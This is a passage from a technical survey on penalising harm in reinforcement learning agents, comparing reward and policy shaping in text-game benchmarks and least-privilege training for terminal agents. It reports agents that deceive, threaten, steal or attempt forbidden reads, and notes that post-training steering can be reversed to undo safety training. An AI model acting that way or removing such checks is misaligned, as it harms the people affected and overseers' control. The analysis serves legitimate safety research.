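In the first two worlds, changing the agent's conduct did not reduce its task reward once training had finished. In Clerk World, it required giving up a lot of reward, and only GG-shaped did so. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that shaping the agent's choices handles hard trade-offs better than changing its reward. They also warn that a sum of two rewards is hard to tune. But none of the agents in their reported results subtracts a weighted harm score, so the results compare shaping with multiplication and do not show how well r − λh would have done.

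The measure of good conduct is also loose. For Playground World and Clerk World, the researchers counted the actions needed for the shortest solution as task actions and all others as normative, except those that make the agent fail. Taken literally, this means that waiting in the post office and making fun of a teammate are both normative. The researchers also note that an increase in normative actions did not cause GG-shaped's task score to fall late in training in Clerk World. At least some of the reward was therefore lost without any increase in help to others.

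The Superhero result uses a better measure, normative actions as a share of all normative and non-normative actions. However, the classifier on average rated shooting the robbers as slightly more acceptable than prompting them to surrender, so it is not obvious why the two agents with multiplied rewards became peaceful. The discrepancy may arise because the published averages are normalised, whereas the agents used raw scores. GG-shaped's inconsistency is easier to explain, because the classifier misjudged some wordings of the peaceful actions.

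### What goes wrong with multiplication

One advantage of multiplication over subtraction is that a larger task reward can't outweigh the harm. If a threat has scores of a = 1 and b = 3, GG-mix turns a reward of 10 points into −20 and a reward of a million points into −2 million.

Because GG-mix multiplies the reward, it cannot penalize a step that earns nothing, and in most text games most steps earn nothing. Suppose the agent threatens the watchman on one step, for no points, and opens the safe on the next for 10. GG-mix gives the threat 0 × (1 − 3) = 0, and if the classifier rates opening the safe as acceptable, the agent keeps a positive reward for it. The threat goes unpunished because the points it leads to come one step later. With subtraction and λ = 5, a harm score of 0.9 on the first step lowers the reward by 4.5 points whether or not that step earns anything.

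The same fault probably explains why GG-pos and GG-mix helped nobody in Clerk World. If helping a customer earns no task reward, the formulas give no bonus for it, though Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small to make up for the lost forms. The formulas also don't obviously explain why GG-pos did optional good deeds in Playground World, where helping a teammate earns no task reward to multiply.

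GG-shaped avoids the problem of zero rewards because it applies the scores to the actor's preferences. But those preferences can be negative, and multiplying a negative preference by a negative score gives a positive number. Suppose the actor's preference is −2 for threatening the watchman and 1 for asking him, which gives the threat a probability of about 5%. Let a − b be −3 for the threat and 2 for the request. The products are 6 and 2, so the probability of the threat rises to 98%, even though the classifier rated it as bad.

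Only differences between preferences affect the probabilities, so adding 3 to both leaves the original policy unchanged. But the products are now 1 × −3 = −3 and 4 × 2 = 8, and the agent almost never makes the threat. Shaping can therefore make two networks with identical policies behave in opposite ways. If the agent subtracted λh from each preference instead, a higher harm score would lower an action's probability relative to the others, whatever the sign of the preferences.

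Multiplication also leaves the designer without a weight to set, because doubling the classifier's scores in GG-pos and GG-mix doubles every reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. In GG-shaped, scaling the classifier's output only makes the agent's choices more or less random and, for a given set of preferences, doesn't change the order of the actions, although Al Nahian and colleagues say it would adjust how often the agent chooses normative actions. A form such as r(1 − λh) would restore the weight, but a step with no task reward would still carry no penalty.

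### Penalising harm relative to a reference action

Subtraction needs scores that are close to zero for acceptable conduct. One way to get them is to compare each action with an acceptable alternative and penalise only the difference. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this for medical treatment, with β as the penalty weight:

R = Y − β · HR

Y is the patient's outcome, and the harm rate HR is the probability that a patient does worse under the chosen treatment than they would have under a reference treatment. The method needs no moral judgements because "harm" here means only a worse outcome.

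The paper opens with a small example in which four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each decision it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would, a harm rate of 0.5. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the average harm rate to 0.25. At the second decision, surgery improves the outcome by an average of 0.25 per patient over medication, so by the same break-even calculation as for the two paths, the agent switches to medication once β exceeds 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

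Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so the method has to estimate the harm rate. If the difference between the two outcomes follows a normal distribution, then

HR = Φ((μ′ − μ)/σ)

Here μ and μ′ are the average outcomes of the chosen and the reference treatment, σ is the standard deviation of the difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A treatment that beats the reference by σ on average still has a harm rate of 16%, and one that is equally good on average has a harm rate of 50%. The penalty therefore favours the reference over some treatments that are better on average, and the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of β.

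Training has two stages. The first subtracts the estimated penalty from every outcome in a set of recorded treatments, and the second runs an ordinary Q-learning method on the adjusted data. The researchers tried this on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments. One set of estimates, which assumes no correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes, is:

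| β | Outcome | Harm rate | Fall in outcome | Fall in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 | – | – |
| 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 12% | 54% |
| 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 16% | 70% |
| 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 | 16% | 76% |

The paper gives a reduction of about 70% for weights above 3. Under other assumptions about the correlation, the reduction at β = 5 is only 58% or 59%. The row for β = 3 is also odd. The agent gave up 0.739 of outcome to avoid 0.146 of harm, or about 5 units of outcome per unit of harm, but with a weight of 3 it should give up no more than 3. By these figures, the policy without a penalty would have scored better even on the penalised objective. Some of the gap may arise because the estimates don't discount later months as training does, and errors in the learned values may explain the rest. A designer therefore can't assume that a trained agent trades outcome against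 harm at the rate the weight specifies.

A reference would also fix the noisy two-path example. If the designer uses an ordinary harmless action with a score of 0.3 as the reference and counts only the excess, the harmful action scores 0.5 and the harmless ones score 0. The break-even weight is then 0.171/0.5, or about 0.34, and any larger weight works. The excess must not go below zero, because doing nothing would then score −0.3 and the agent would receive extra reward for every idle step.

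### A reward with several penalties

Agents that operate computers can do several kinds of harm at once, and designers often give each kind its own weight. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to complete tasks without using more access than each task needs. The model works through a command line and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. Its reward for one attempt at a task is

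R = 0.60S + 0.20E − 0.20P − 0.05U + 0.10H − 0.75B − 0.05Fᵤ − 0.12Fᵣ

The positive terms reward success (S), sufficient evidence for the answer (E) and correctly handing a problem to a person (H, not the harm total used earlier). The negative terms penalise excess access (P), long or repetitive sequences of actions (U), the severity of blocked actions (B), malformed actions (Fᵤ) and forbidden reads (Fᵣ).

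The largest penalty is for attempting actions that the environment blocks, even though these cause no damage. Tu and Tu want the model to stop attempting them because a block may fail in another environment. If severity runs from 0 to 1, a successful attempt at a task that includes one blocked action of the highest severity receives a reward of 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.75 = 0.05, before any other deductions. The term for forbidden reads subtracts only 0.12 for each read. If a task required a forbidden read, the model would still gain by reading the file, unless the penalty for excess access were large enough to cancel the gain.

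To compute the excess access P, a program rates every action on six dimensions, such as writing data, reaching outside services and reading secrets, then subtracts the level the task requires and sets negative results to zero. Like the harm rate, P measures harm relative to an acceptable standard, so this term doesn't penalise the model for access it needs. Tu and Tu based the ratings on fixed rules and checks instead of a learned judge because a learned reward can fit its training data well and still lead to poor behaviour.

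On 500 tasks held out from training, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess access rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, while the share that succeeded with excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Overall success therefore rose from 68.92% to 99.27%. About nine-tenths of the gain in success without excess access came from completing more tasks, and about a tenth came from using less access. Training had a clearer effect on attempted violations. On 200 held-out tasks of kinds absent from training, the untrained model made 52 forbidden reads and the trained model made none.

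These results come from the best of three training runs, which reached 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29% safe success on a smaller test. All three improved on the untrained model's 61.65% on that test, but a designer should expect a result closer to 86% from a single run. The smaller test used tasks from the same set of 500, which makes the final figure somewhat optimistic.

Tu and Tu chose the reward weights by hand and did not try substantially different ones, so nobody knows how much the 0.75 weight contributed. On an outside benchmark that tests whether a model picks tools with more access than necessary, the trained model picked such tools in 45.0% of cases and the untrained model in 45.2%. After 400 more training steps on a mix that included tasks of that kind, with the same reward weights, the rate fell to 38.05%.

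## Penalising the reward or the choice of action: experiments in text games

In their Jiminy Cricket games, Hendrycks and colleagues compared reward shaping with policy shaping, which lowers the agent's preference for a harmful action when it chooses what to do. Policy shaping reduced harm more, but they also gave it a much larger penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is better to penalise the reward or the choice of action.

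### The games and the measures

The Jiminy Cricket games come from Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. Together they contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects, whereas the three games of Al Nahian and colleagues have 12 locations in all. The annotations cover whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and trespassing is a 1. A failed attempt counts one degree lower, so attempted theft is a 1.

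The agents in the comparison are versions of CALM, a text-game agent from 2020. At each step a small language model, trained on transcripts of people playing other text games, proposes a list of commands. A Q-learning network then estimates the value of each command.

Agents of this kind get stuck early, so they would reach few morally significant scenes if they always started at the beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues started the agent from five places in each game, reached by following an expert walkthrough for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its steps. This let the unshaped agent encounter 240% more distinct annotations. Each run used eight copies of the game in parallel, with at most 100 actions per episode. The researchers stopped a run after 5,000 of its 15,000 steps if the agent had not scored any points.

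They measured progress as the share of the remaining score that the agent earned:

Percent Completion = 100 × (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

If a game has 350 points and the walkthrough has already earned 150 of them, an agent that finishes with 160 has earned 10 of the remaining 200, so it has completed 5%. The measure of harm, Immorality, is the sum of the degrees of all acts in an episode that are bad for others. For example, a theft of degree 2 and two lies of degree 1 give an Immorality of 4.

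An agent that gets further in a game has more chances to do harm, so the researchers also divided Immorality by Percent Completion to get Relative Immorality. This ratio can be misleading because it also falls when an agent scores more points without doing less harm. An agent that used an untrained network to choose among CALM's commands had a lower Immorality than the trained agent (2.75 compared with 3.13), but a higher Relative Immorality (3.12 compared with 0.85) because it completed only 0.88% of the games.

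### How policy shaping works

At each step, the agent with policy shaping does the following:

1. The language model proposes commands, and the network estimates a Q-value for each.
2. The harm prior, RoBERTa-large trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS, scores each command for harm.
3. The agent subtracts λ = 10 from the Q-value of every command with a harm score above τ = 0.39, the threshold from the walkthrough test.
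4. The agent converts the adjusted values into probabilities and draws a command at random according to them.

In symbols, the adjusted value is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[h(a) > τ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The conversion into probabilities is the softmax:

P(a) = exp(Q′(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q′(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the proposed commands b.

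If an agent has only two options, and values threatening the watchman at 10 and asking him for the key at 4, it makes the threat 99.8% of the time without a penalty. Subtracting a penalty of 10 from the threat's value changes the values to 0 and 4, and the agent makes the threat 1.8% of the time. If the threat were worth 16, the adjusted values would be 6 and 4, and the agent would make the threat 88% of the time. A weight of 10 therefore prevents most harmful actions only when their values exceed those of harmless actions by much less than 10.

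Policy shaping can also leave earlier decisions unchanged. In the crowbar example, a penalty on the reward for breaking the lock lowered the value of picking up the crowbar. If policy shaping is applied only when the agent chooses an action, and the Q-values are still learned from the task reward alone, picking up the crowbar keeps its full value. The agent may then walk to the safe repeatedly without opening it.

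### Results

| Method | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Policy shaping with unthresholded scores | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
| Policy shaping with the utilitarian prior | 2.44 | 3.96 | 0.62 |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Policy shaping with the oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
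| Reward shaping with the oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |

The oracle replaces the learned harm prior with the games' own labels. Policy shaping with the learned prior lowered Immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and hardly changed Percent Completion. Policy shaping also kept harm below the unshaped agent's level throughout training, which matters if an agent learns where its mistakes hurt people.

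The paper's text reports a larger effect than its tables show. It gives the cut in Immorality as 64% and says that 23 of the 25 games improved. The tables show 22, because Immorality rose in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*. The 64% probably comes from dividing by the wrong number, as the difference of 1.23 is about 65% of 1.90, the lower figure. The same mistake would also explain another percentage in the paper. When Hendrycks and colleagues counted only acts of degree 3, the utilitarian prior averaged 0.040 and the commonsense prior 0.054. They call this a 34% reduction, but it is 26%. The result is still interesting because the utilitarian prior, which was worse overall, did better on the gravest harms.

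Two games account for about half of the average cut. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. Across the other 23 games the average fell from 2.53 to 1.88, or 26%, and the reduction in the median game was 29%. Neither *Starcross* nor *Moonmist* shows an agent giving up points to avoid harm. In *Starcross*, the unshaped agent made no progress and caused more than twice as much harm as the agent with the untrained network. In *Moonmist*, the shaped agent completed slightly more of the game than the unshaped one.

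The overall result held when Ammanabrolu and colleagues reran the policy-shaped agent in 2022, with five random seeds per experiment. On the original measure, its Immorality was 1.98, 38% lower than the unshaped agent's 3.17. It again did better in 22 of 25 games, though their set includes *Suspended* instead of *Sherlock*. Results for individual games varied more: in *Cutthroats*, the shaped agent had originally done more harm than the unshaped one, but now did less. The unshaped agent's results almost exactly match the originals in every shared game, so the repetition tests only the shaped agent.

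### Place and strength

Reward shaping reduced Immorality by 31% and policy shaping reduced it by 39%. With the oracle, the reductions were 60% and 96%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that reward shaping is less effective. However, for each flagged action, they subtracted only 0.5 from the reward in reward shaping, but 10 from the action's Q-value in policy shaping.

The softmax makes this difference very large. When a harmful and a harmless command have equal value, subtracting 10 from the value of the harmful one means the agent chooses it about once in 22,000 times. With a reward penalty of 0.5, an agent that has learned perfectly values the harmful command 0.5 lower and still chooses it 38% of the time. In the watchman example, the penalty lowers the value of the threat from 10 to 9.5, and the agent still threatens him more than 99% of the time.

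Penalties on later steps can raise that 0.5 to at most 5. If an action leads to a flagged action on every later step, the total loss at γ = 0.9 is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which is half of what policy shaping subtracts at once. An agent with such a weak penalty would probably keep doing harm even with perfect labels, so the figure of 1.26 for reward shaping with the oracle is weak evidence of how well reward shaping can do at its best.

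The experiment also did not use reward shaping's main advantage, which is that it can take an action's consequences into account. The reward-shaped agent with the learned prior apparently used the same scores for the same bare commands as the policy-shaped agent, so its penalty came after the action but drew on no extra information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might work better than either alone.

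### Thresholded and raw scores

The agent with unthresholded scores subtracted ten times each command's harm score from the command's Q-value, so a command with a harm score of 0.3 lost 3 points. It did worse than the thresholded agent on both measures, with an Immorality of 2.42 compared with 1.90 and a completion of 3.08% compared with 3.64%. The thresholded agent caused less harm in 18 of the 25 games and tied in two.

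Hendrycks and colleagues put this down to noise in the harm prior. The five actions from the earlier example of the watchman show how noise costs the agent points. Assume that the agent values all five equally:

| Action | Harm score | Probability with raw scores | Probability with τ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten the watchman | 0.90 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Force the rusty gate | 0.40 | 1.8% | Under 0.1% |
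| Take the watchman's key | 0.30 | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| Ask for the key | 0.10 | 35.3% | 33.3% |
| Wait | 0.05 | 58.2% | 33.3% |

With raw scores, the agent spends more than half its time waiting, because waiting has the lowest score. The threshold ignores small differences of this kind, so the agent chooses among the commands that pass based on task reward. The threshold also lets the agent take the key freely, which raw scores would have discouraged.

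Raw scores therefore lead to more harm when a harmful command scores only a little higher than the harmless ones around it. If a theft scores 0.5 and the alternatives score 0.3, the theft loses only 2 points relative to them, and a moderately higher task value makes up for that. With the threshold, a flagged command loses the full 10 points however uncertain the prior is, so part of the threshold's advantage may again come from a stronger penalty. Raw scores with a larger λ might have reduced harm further, but they would probably have reduced the agent's progress even more.

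### The gap between the prior and the oracle

With perfect labels, policy shaping reduced Immorality from 3.13 to 0.13. The learned prior achieved 41% of that reduction. Since both agents used the same λ in the same place, errors in the learned prior's scores explain the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues expect stronger models of commonsense morality to close the gap.

The oracle uses labels for what an action does in the current situation. Even with a better understanding of morality, a prior that reads only the command could not match it when the command doesn't reveal the harm, as with the button that floods the building.

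Even the oracle didn't prevent all harm. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to situations that the underlying agent cannot avoid. In *The Witness*, Immorality fell only from 1.85 to 1.06. One possible cause is how CALM handles commands that the game doesn't understand. The agent tries other commands from its list until one works, so it can end up with a harmful command if the game understands none of the harmless ones.

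### Agents that complete less than 4% of a game

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their method steers agents towards moral behaviour without sacrificing performance, but the agents earn less than 4% of the remaining score. The expert walkthroughs, which complete every game, have an average Immorality of 14.12 per episode, more than seven times that of the policy-shaped agent. The figure is 37.6 in *Zork II* and zero in *Deadline*. The experts took direct routes, so some of this harm may be avoidable. Still, the figures suggest that in many games, scoring points conflicts with good conduct mostly after the place where the agents get stuck.

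That conflict appears early in *Zork I*, where the player earns points by breaking into a house and taking things from it. With the oracle, the agent's Immorality fell from 4.84 to 0.06, but its completion fell from 5.32% to 2.57%. With the learned prior, completion rose to 6.49%, but Immorality fell only to 4.32. The agent probably kept its points because the prior missed the harmful acts that earn them. A harm penalty that barely lowers completion may therefore be failing to detect harm.

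Immorality was lower with policy shaping at all five starting points, but the change in completion varied between them, which the average does not show. Completion fell from 4.59% to 3.73% when agents started a fifth of the way through the walkthrough, and rose from 3.10% to 4.02% when they started three-fifths of the way through.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the shaped agent causes less harm simply because it does less. Both agents earn most of their points early in an episode and then continue to cause harm at a steady rate, so stopping an unshaped agent after a few dozen actions would reduce harm while losing few points. The researchers cut episodes off at every possible length and found that policy shaping reduced Immorality by more than stopping early did.

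### Training the agent to propose fewer harmful actions

A penalty on the agent's choice affects only which of the language model's proposed commands the agent picks. Ammanabrolu and colleagues instead changed the proposals. Their agent, GALAD, uses Delphi's moral judgements to weight the recorded game actions from which the language model learns. The training data are transcripts of over 500 games played by people and a collection in which programs with perfect knowledge of 31 games chose the actions. None of these games are in the Jiminy Cricket set.

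An ordinary language model learns to reproduce a recorded action a in a context x by reducing the loss −log P(a | x). If the model gives the recorded action a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.69. GALAD uses

L = c · (1 − P(bad | x, a)) · (−log P(a | x))

where 1 − P(bad | x, a) is the weight from Delphi's judgement. The constant c, which the researchers set to 10, scales every example equally and so doesn't change their relative influence. An action that Delphi considers certainly bad has a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from it.

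This loss reduces the influence of harmful actions on training but doesn't teach the model to avoid them, so an action with P(bad) = 0.8 still becomes a little more likely each time it occurs in the data. GALAD also applies no penalty during play. The model proposes 40 commands, and the Q-learning network picks among them for task reward alone, so it treats any harmful command that gets through the filter like any other command.

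Ammanabrolu and colleagues counted harmful acts without weighting them by severity, because crowd workers often disagreed with the games' severity labels. The figures below are therefore lower than those in the original results.

| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) | Harm / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no conditioning | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| Policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| Policy shaping with GALAD's training data | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
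| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad actions | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |
| GALAD with the oracle | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

The paper reports 25% less harmful behaviour than policy shaping, but this figure refers to the ratio of harm to completion rate, which was 0.33 compared with 0.44. Harm itself was 15% lower, at 1.26 compared with 1.48, and the rest of the improvement comes from a higher completion rate.

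GALAD's advantage looks larger against the policy-shaped agent with the same training data. The additional data taught that agent's proposing model more commands that work, and the agent's harm rose by 46%, from 1.48 to 2.16, despite its penalty. GALAD learned from the same data with Delphi's weights and did 42% less harm. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty came from RoBERTa and the weights from the much larger Delphi, but it suggests that a better proposing model can undo much of what policy shaping achieves.

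Reversing the weights, so that the model learned most from the actions Delphi rated as bad, raised harm to 2.20 and lowered completion to 3.49%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues take this as evidence that good conduct sometimes helps an agent make progress. Good conduct and progress don't always conflict in these games, at least in the parts that agents reach.

The GALAD paper also compares reward shaping with policy shaping using a weight of 10 for both. This time, reward shaping led to more harm than GALAD alone and a completion rate 35% lower. But the same weight again produces penalties of different strengths. Policy shaping subtracts 10 once, when the agent chooses an action. A penalty on the reward accumulates over the episode, and here it was proportional to the raw harm score. If every harmless command scores 0.1, the agent loses one point of reward on every step, which at γ = 0.9 lowers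 the value of any long route by up to 10. The reward penalty was probably too weak in the original experiment and too strong in this one. To separate the effect of where the penalty is applied from the effect of its strength, researchers would have to try a range of weights for each method and compare the harm at equal levels of completion.

GALAD runs faster than policy shaping with a comparable prior. Policy shaping took up to five times as long, even with a version of Delphi less than a tenth of the size. But GALAD is less flexible, because changing what it proposes means retraining its language model, whereas a designer can change λ or τ at any time.

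### Larger games with menus of actions

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, has 134 text games in which the player chooses from a menu instead of typing commands. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of violation, including deception, killing and theft, as well as gains in power and losses to other characters' wellbeing. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), reinforcement learning agents without ethical safeguards achieve their goals most often in these games and also behave unethically most often.

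Pan and colleagues' shaped agent extends the Jiminy Cricket formula to several kinds of harm. Immorality, power-seeking and loss of wellbeing each have a score, a threshold and a weight, and the agent subtracts the weight of every score that exceeds its threshold. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a version of this agent for 50,000 steps on each of ten games. They used weights of 1, 1 and 2 and thresholds of −3, −3 and −8, which they describe as similar to the original settings. The weights are far below the 10 used in Jiminy Cricket, so each penalty is mild. If the scores convert to probabilities in the usual way, a threshold of −3 flags anything with a probability of harm above about 5%, so penalties are frequent.

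| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 |
| No conditioning | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |

The penalty reduced the agent's violations by 35% and its points by 7%. The penalised agent committed almost as few violations as an agent that chooses at random, and earned more than twice as many points. This is stronger evidence than the Jiminy Cricket results that a penalty can be compatible with doing the task, because these agents earn more than a quarter of the available points. However, the evidence comes from only ten games, and the results varied widely among them. For killing, the unshaped agent's average was 162, with a standard deviation of 190.

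In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) go through Pan and colleagues' results by category of harm. The shaped agent did better than the unshaped one in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that the labels for deception include white lies and lies of omission, which the commonsense part of ETHICS doesn't clearly mark as wrong. A prior trained on ETHICS can't discourage lies that the dataset leaves unlabelled. They also suggest that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical choice, but they did not have the data to check.

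Prompt instructions can make language-model agents behave better in these games without a penalty. Pan and colleagues prompted a GPT-4 agent to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that this agent was marginally worse than the uninstructed one in deception but better in all the other categories. An agent that Pan and colleagues also told not to care about achievements behaved best. Some achievements can only be earned by behaving badly, such as one that requires the player to be very cruel to a child. Mujtaba and colleagues tried similar instructions with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and violations fell from 104 to 97. But that model scored hardly more points than random choice, so its results are a poor guide to how capable language-model agents respond.

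### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba and colleagues also tested a way of adding the harm prior to an agent that has already finished training. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm on labelled scenes from other MACHIAVELLI games. Each classifier's scores yield a set of probabilities over the available actions, with the lowest-scoring action the most likely. The agent then mixes these with its own:

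π(a) = (1 − α) · P_task(a) + α · P_harm(a)

Here P_task is the softmax of the agent's Q-values, and P_harm is the distribution from the classifiers. The mixing weight α runs from 0, where only the task counts, to 1, where only the harm scores count. The designer can change α without retraining the agent.

Mixing probabilities can leave a harmful action much more likely than subtracting a penalty would. Suppose a trained agent would threaten the watchman 95% of the time, and the classifiers give the threat a probability near zero. At α = 0.5, the agent still threatens him about 48% of the time. Subtracting 10 from the Q-value of the threat instead would reduce the rate from 95% to about 0.1%. Mixing also makes the agent worse at choosing between harmless actions, because P_harm divides its share evenly between two actions that look equally harmless, even if one wins the game and the other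 loses it.

At α = 0.5, violations fell from 162 to 100 and points from 29.7% to 15.6%. At α = 1, violations were 95 and points 11.9%, the same as for random choice. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than penalties during training. The steered agents did commit slightly fewer violations in total than the agent trained with a penalty, which committed 106, but they earned about half as many points or fewer.

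The researchers' own data suggest that the classifiers contributed little to the fall in total violations. In a further experiment, they steered agents towards harm instead of away from it. The table shows both directions for the agent trained without a penalty. Each entry averages over agents that the researchers steered on one kind of violation at a time.

| α | Points, away from harm | Violations, away from harm | Points, towards harm | Violations, towards harm |
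|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 19.3 | 107.8 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 17.1 | 109.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 15.6 | 109.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 14.4 | 109.8 |

At α = 0.2, total violations fell from 162 to 106 when the classifiers discouraged harm and to 108 when they encouraged it. Points fell by the same amount in both cases. Most of the reduction must therefore come from disturbing the agent's trained policy, which had learned to do harm where harm earned points. An agent that follows this policy less closely does less harm and earns fewer points. Only the difference between the two directions reflects the classifiers' contribution. For total violations, that difference is 2 at α = 0.2 and 13 at α = 0.8.

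A classifier has a much larger effect on the particular harm it targets. At α = 0.8, killings stood at 74 when the classifier discouraged them and at 144 when it encouraged them. For deception, the figures were 71 and 159. These results are better than the classifiers' accuracy would suggest. The killing classifier caught 94% of the true cases, but its combined score for catching cases and avoiding false alarms implies that only about 11% of its flags were correct. The method uses no threshold, so the ranking of the actions on a menu matters more than the number of false alarms.

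Steering an agent away from one harm can also increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. When the method uses several classifiers, it weights them equally, so a designer can't yet make it penalise killing more than lying.

Adding this steering to the agent trained with a penalty barely reduced its violations, from 105.7 to 104.0 at α = 0.2, while its points fell by a third, from 27.7% to 18.3%. Steering in the opposite direction undid its training on the targeted harm. At α = 0.8, killings rose from 102 to 163, the level of an agent trained without a penalty. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as an advantage for designers who need to correct a mistaken penalty without retraining, but anyone else who can change how the agent selects its actions can also use it.

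## Phasing the penalty in during training

A designer can also change λ during training. Designers usually start with a small penalty, or none, and raise it to full strength once the agent can do some of the task.

### Too early or too late

Suppose a task earns 10 points, and an untrained agent that acts at random completes it in 2% of episodes. Its harm scores add up to 0.5 per episode, and some of them are false alarms. With λ = 1, an episode of random attempts is worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, while standing still is worth 0. The agent therefore learns to stand still and never learns to complete the task every time, which would be worth 9.5 with the same harm score. With λ = 0.1, random attempts are worth 0.15, so the agent has a reason to keep trying. Once it completes the task in half of its episodes, the designer can raise λ to 1, because an attempt is then still worth 4.5 on average.

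Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, describe how heavy penalties for early violations can deter an agent from exploring risky situations that offer high rewards. Something similar can happen with language models. In *TherapyGym* (2026), researchers trained a therapy chatbot on a reward for therapeutic skill minus a penalty for safety violations, with the penalty's weight held constant at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. At 0.2 and 1, the total reward often turned negative early in training and learning became unstable. With no penalty, the chatbot still gained skill, but its violation rate rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The researchers settled on 0.1. Negative rewards alone probably don't explain the instability, because the training method compares attempts with one another, and subtracting the same amount from all of them changes nothing. More likely, differences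 in the penalty outweighed differences in skill. Because the researchers tried only constant weights, it is unknown whether 0.2 would have worked if the penalty had been phased in gradually.

A penalty introduced late may fail to change a harmful habit the agent has already learned. In the example of the safe, threatening the watchman earns 10 points and has a harm score of 0.9, while asking him earns 4 points and has a score of 0.1. An agent that trains without a penalty may settle on threats before it discovers that asking works, and so value asking at 0. When a penalty with λ = 10 is added, the value of the threat drops from 10 to 1, which is still above 0. Asking would be worth 3, but an agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value will seldom try it. Many agents also explore less as training goes on, so the habit can last longer if the penalty is added later.

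Harm also accumulates before the penalty starts. If the agent threatens the watchman once per episode and the penalty starts after 1,000 episodes, the agent will already have made 1,000 threats. This hardly matters in a game, but is a serious problem if the agent learns among people.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' work on intrinsic fear gives the clearest account of a schedule for the penalty weight. Their model learns from the agent's own catastrophes, while a harm prior learns from human moral judgement, but both enter the agent's learning in much the same way.

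The method addresses forgetting in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q-values with a neural network trained on a store of past experience. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, they become rare in that store, and the network can forget which actions lead to them. The agent then makes the same mistakes again. A large negative reward does not solve this, because the experiences that carry it also disappear from the store.

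Lipton and colleagues therefore train a separate fear model F alongside the agent:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer. The number of these states is the fear radius.
2. The earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. If the catastrophe comes on turn 30 and the fear radius is 5, the danger buffer gains 5 states and the safe buffer gains 25.
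3. After every turn, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer. It learns to output 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones.
4. The agent subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by λ, from the target of its Q-learning update.

The modified target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The paper's version of this formula leaves out γ. With λ = 0.5, moving to a state with F = 0.9 lowers the target by 0.45. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep all of them, and the fear model continues to learn from them long after they stop happening.

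Lipton and colleagues describe F as a probability of catastrophe, but drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer inflates its estimates. With 25 safe states for every 5 dangerous ones, a state that leads to catastrophe one time in five would get a score of about 0.56. The inflation grows as catastrophes become rarer. A designer who wants a penalty proportional to the real risk would have to correct for this.

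Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, later varied the threshold at which a similar fear response begins.

### The linear schedule

Lipton and colleagues raise the weight in a straight line until it reaches full strength at step k:

λₜ = min(λ, λt/k)

The table below shows how the weight changes for λ = 0.5 and k = 1,000. The last column gives the penalty for a state with F = 0.8.

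| Step t | λₜ | Penalty at F = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
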